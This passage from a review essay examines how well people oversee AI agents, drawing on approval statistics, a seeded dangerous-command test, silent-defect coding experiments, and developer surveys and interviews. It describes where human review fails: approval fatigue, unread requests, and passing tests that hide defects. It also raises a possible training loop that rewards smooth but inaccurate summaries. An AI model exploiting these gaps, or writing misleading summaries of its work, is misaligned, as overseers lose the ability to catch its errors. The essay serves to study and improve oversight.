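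Checking and persuasion seemed to happen together in Matschak and colleagues' results, which doesn't fit a strict choice between the two. The account also doesn't obviously explain why expert-written explanations did so much worse than AI-written ones on the law-school questions, since a reader could compare either kind with the argument. Participants rated the AI-written ones as clearer, so they may have been easier to use.

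A probability such as 55% gives readers nothing to check, but it can help them decide which answers to examine more closely. This only works if the AI assigns lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. On the law-school questions, the AI often assigned very high probabilities to its mistakes, and showing the probabilities didn't improve accuracy.

A more defensible account is that an explanation helps when it leads people to evidence that could show the work is wrong, and checking that evidence takes no more effort than they are willing to make. People skip checks that take too much effort, but making a check easier can't make up for missing evidence.

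### What a better display could include

For the flight, a useful specification would include a line such as "Extra cost: 125 dollars. Limit: 100 dollars. Not met." The software should take the charge from the airline's page or the booking record, because the agent's notes may have left out the fee. It should also mark requirements that the evidence contradicts differently from those for which the agent found no evidence. In the second Microsoft study, participants wanted to know what the agent had failed to find, and one praised the specification as the only display that showed this.

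A long list of assumptions would have the same problem as a long trace. The Washington team found little sign that nine alternatives reduced deference more than three did (a further drop of 0.08, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.10), so a small sample may be enough. What to include should also depend on the user. A designer who tried Sidecar did not care which algorithm the agent had picked, but wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font.

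Software could make a first selection of decisions for users to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to pick the one decision a user most needs to confirm, with one or two pieces of evidence from the trace. The model labels a decision as essential to disclose if, for example, it breaks an explicit limit or risks substantial rework. The prompt states that every run contains a decision worth confirming, which is true of the researchers' test cases. In everyday use, such a prompt could produce a warning for every booking, and people would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

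Timing also matters, because users can more easily act on a decision to stop the agent while its work is unfinished. But Sidecar's users found suggestions tiring if they came too quickly or were about things too far ahead.

Any such display needs a larger test than those run so far. If the ordinary trace lets people catch 54% of seeded errors, as in the third Microsoft study, and a new design raises this to 75%, a researcher would need roughly 80 errors per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Microsoft team had 24 errors per display.

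## How closely people check agents at work

At work, people decide for themselves how much of an agent's output to read, usually with something else to finish, whereas participants in an experiment check it because a researcher has asked them to. Much of the evidence on checking at work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users can have it ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, or let it act without asking.

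### What users approve

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

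The figures fit that account, but they don't show that interrupting an agent catches the mistakes that approving its actions would have caught. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In others, users interrupted because the agent was slow or stuck, or because they wanted to take the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener to delegate from the start. Oversight was also less common on complex tasks. Among agents that use Anthropic's models through its public API, people had some involvement in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on simple ones.

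In the August figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. Most of the permission requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex.

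The plan figure supports a more favorable reading, in which users save their attention for the decisions that matter to them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who works this way would argue over a plan but approve the commands for it with little checking.

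But people don't necessarily read plans closely either. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or moved straight on. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. This was sometimes reasonable, as when one of them spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another lost half an hour when the software went live because they had skipped a section. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught errors.

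Some of the evidence that people approve requests out of habit is that many try to avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Researchers call the underlying problem approval fatigue, which means that people who get too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may be approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work.

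Closer attention wouldn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information (a few cases had both problems). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Because the study covers only reported failures, it can't show how often unread approvals do harm.

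### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test to find out how many bad requests people approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

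Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check that Anthropic had built to take over most approvals blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
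| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software check missed, or about 5%, so having these testers review commands after the software would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

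The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so some may have assumed that damage to a test environment didn't matter. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably refuse more often. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was meant to be obvious. In ordinary work, a harmful command may be subtler and may appear only after weeks of harmless ones. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what any particular developer would catch, but the rate would have to be many times higher for manual approval to match the automated check on these commands.

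Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells Claude Code and wanted to make automated approval the default. It published the test in the article announcing that change. A check is likely to do best on the dangers its builders anticipated. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in this test, so readers cannot tell good judgement from a readiness to refuse.

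It supports the test with data from real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged more trivial incidents in one mode, that mode's rate of serious harm would look lower.

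Automated approval became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. In late October Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment's 13.6% detection rate casts some doubt on that advice, but someone who sets out to examine one important change is in a better position than someone who has been answering requests all afternoon. The experiment didn't test that kind of deliberate review, so it can't show how well it works.

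### Finished work that looked right

The 36 people in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment had far more opportunity to check an agent's work than someone approving a command, which takes a second or two. Each used the agent to write six short Python functions. Every function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it, and participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. For two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

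People found and fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects (39%). A 72nd planned case had no usable result. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
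| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few people skipped checking altogether. The largest group of failures came from checks that could pass even when the defect was present.

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. A sensible test with a cancelled charge would also miss it, because the code handled those correctly. A test with an approved charge of 40 dollars and a refund of 40 dollars would catch it, because the balance should be zero and the code gives 40. To think of that test, a person has to ask what a refund should do to the total, which is part of the reasoning they had handed to the agent.

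People fixed this defect, the easiest in the study, 75% of the time, and the hardest 8% of the time. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

People's confidence was almost no guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for defects that people fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They may have judged their effort quite accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion about the code.

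People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily rank reviewers who miss defects above those who catch them.

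Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. The feedback may have taught them to check better, but it may also have taught them that the study contained traps, as one participant suspected, a clear warning that ordinary work seldom provides.

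A visible failure might have a similar effect. In another two of the six tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after one of these failures, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct piece of work came in between. One possible explanation is that a failure makes people alert and a single success puts them at ease again.

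The evidence for this is weak because the 11 cases come from only six people, and the published overall rate implies one more success than these two groups contain, which could turn the 9% into 18%. People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it in 39% of cases. If alertness had simply worn off, the later group's rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen far below it. The order of tasks or chance may account for much of the difference, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

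### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they checked their agents' code and the actions they approved. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who reviewed code carefully were evidently not much more careful about approving actions.

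The 61% is less alarming than it may seem because it includes every developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without reading it can be reasonable, and they treat these answers as reported habits, not mistakes.

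Developers can return to new code, usually shown as a display of the changed lines, but they have to judge an action before it happens, often in the middle of other work. An action may also leave no trace in the code, as when an agent reads a file of passwords. Developers who inspected displays of changed lines were also less likely to approve actions unread for four of the seven types, but only 20% of all respondents kept or audited records of what their agents did.

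Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without reading it, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the result. Still, it gives companies no evidence that circulating stories of disasters would make developers check more carefully.

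All of these answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

Interviews give a better idea of what people do instead of reading everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu spoke to 17 developers who used agents regularly. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they leaned on four shortcuts:

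- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over summaries, file lists and the agent's reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

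Each shortcut saves a lot of time but can fail in a known way. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still lose the 40-dollar fee. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed its tests. People who defer to the agent on unfamiliar material rely on it most where they are least able to notice a mistake. In the same experiment, beginners fixed only 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

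Dhanorkar and colleagues nevertheless defend the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations", because agents produce more than anyone can read. Their interviewees also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a throwaway demonstration. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, 12 of the 17 people worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would make the shortcuts more tempting and the mistakes they miss harder to find.

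### Does using agents erode the ability to check them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think impatience is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test an agent in advance for everything it might do, so somebody has to supervise it as it works. Supervision takes attention and knowledge of the job. But people who hand the job to an agent practise it less, and after long stretches of approving good work they learn to stop looking. They are then badly placed to deal with a rare and serious error. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem with industrial controllers in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

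Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk that applies only to systems trained on human responses. If a tired reviewer approves work because it reads smoothly, and a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over accurate ones. Those summaries would make the next reviewer's job even harder. They present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

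The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with attention falling within a session. *Looks Fine to Me* supports the premise that checking requires skill, since better programmers caught more defects. It is much less certain that months of using agents wear that skill away. Mitchell and colleagues support that claim with research into other kinds of automation, people's own reports of losing touch with their work, and early findings about brain activity in people who write essays with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, experience with agents had no detectable relationship with catching defects. But the study covered only 36 people at one point in time, and measuring gradual decline would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly over a year or more.

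Others would say that people should check less as agents improve, because each check is less likely to prevent a loss. Suppose a developer takes 20 seconds to read a request properly and their time is worth $1 a minute, so each reading costs about 33 cents. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a careful reading catches half of those, reading is worthwhile only when the harm would cost more than about $670. If the agent improves until one request in 10,000 is harmful, that threshold rises to about $6,700. Being able to undo an action also reduces the loss, which makes reading less worthwhile.

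On this view, people are mostly right to check less, and where they aren't, the remedy is to make agents safer to leave alone. Many developers seem to agree. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted autonomy to be bounded, observable or reversible. Anthropic argued in its February study against rules that require a person to approve every action, saying they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in that position, but its later experiment suggests that requiring people to click to approve can achieve very little.

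The same calculation also shows what worries Mitchell and colleagues. If the agent doesn't improve but fatigue cuts the share of harmful requests that the developer catches from 50% to 5%, the threshold rises to about 6,700 dollars, as it did when harmful requests became ten times rarer. Reading is equally pointless in both cases, and the developer will feel equally justified in giving it up, even though harmful requests are now as common as ever. A person deciding how much to check can't easily tell which situation they are in, particularly if they are as confident about the defects they miss as about those they catch.

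Reversibility has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice a problem before they can undo it. A developer can correct the refund code in a minute, but if nobody spots the error for three months, the members will have paid the wrong amounts all that time.

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections to their argument. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second is that better tools would help. They partly accept this, but note that even a good explanation needs an alert and knowledgeable reader. The third is that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary, which they doubt because it relies on progress that hasn't yet occurred.

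Their remedies leave room for selective checking. They want agents to act freely within clear limits and send people only the decisions that need human judgement. Software should check whatever doesn't need judgement, and reviewers should see related changes together. They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to show when a reviewer's attention has slipped. The disagreement is over who should pay to keep people competent. A developer who weighs each request separately has no reason to spend time on practice that will matter only in a future emergency, so an employer that wants the skill will have to pay for it.

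### Users who aren't programmers

According to The Decoder, software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Research on how people check agents also concentrates on software. Programmers can supervise agents more easily than most people, because they can run tests, see exactly which lines changed and usually restore an earlier version. They are also better able to understand what an agent proposes to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that when a request shows only a raw command, typically only technical users can judge it.

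*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about other professions. The study observed 20 employees of a large technology company, divided equally between designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to use the same agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left. Unless the participant intervened, the agent would invent that information from other columns, such as working patterns, and then "predict" it from the same columns, which made the resulting accuracy of 90% or more meaningless.

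Fifteen people ended up with a working model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who built them noticed it. Expertise in data science helped only a little, since four of the six experts who built a model missed the flaw, as did seven of the nine novices. Two novices had the agents check their own or each other's work. Both produced complete reports but missed the flaw. People who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in what they produced (correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better.

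Seven of the 12 novices also overestimated how involved they would be in the work, and none underestimated it. They had been describing their usual work rather than an unfamiliar, timed task, so the mismatch doesn't quite mean they failed to do what they said they would. With only 20 people from one company, the study can show that the problem extends beyond programmers but not how common it is.

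Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions measured how often people got work done with an agent, not how well they checked it. A session counted as a "verified success" if a model judged that it had achieved its goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's own confirmation. Work with a defect that nobody noticed could meet that standard. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, and people in other occupations in 26%. Knowledge of the task mattered more, with novices at 15% and everyone from intermediate upwards at 28% to 33%. However, the model judged expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent, so some of the link between expertise and success is built into the measure.

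These findings are mixed on how well the traveller could check the flight agent. The traveller has no test suite and may have no way to reverse a charge. But understanding a request like "Pay 125 dollars to change this flight" takes no technical knowledge, and the traveller knows the limit was 100 dollars. A booking also involves only a handful of approvals, while a coding session can involve hundreds, so fatigue should be less of a problem unless the agent asks about every page it opens.
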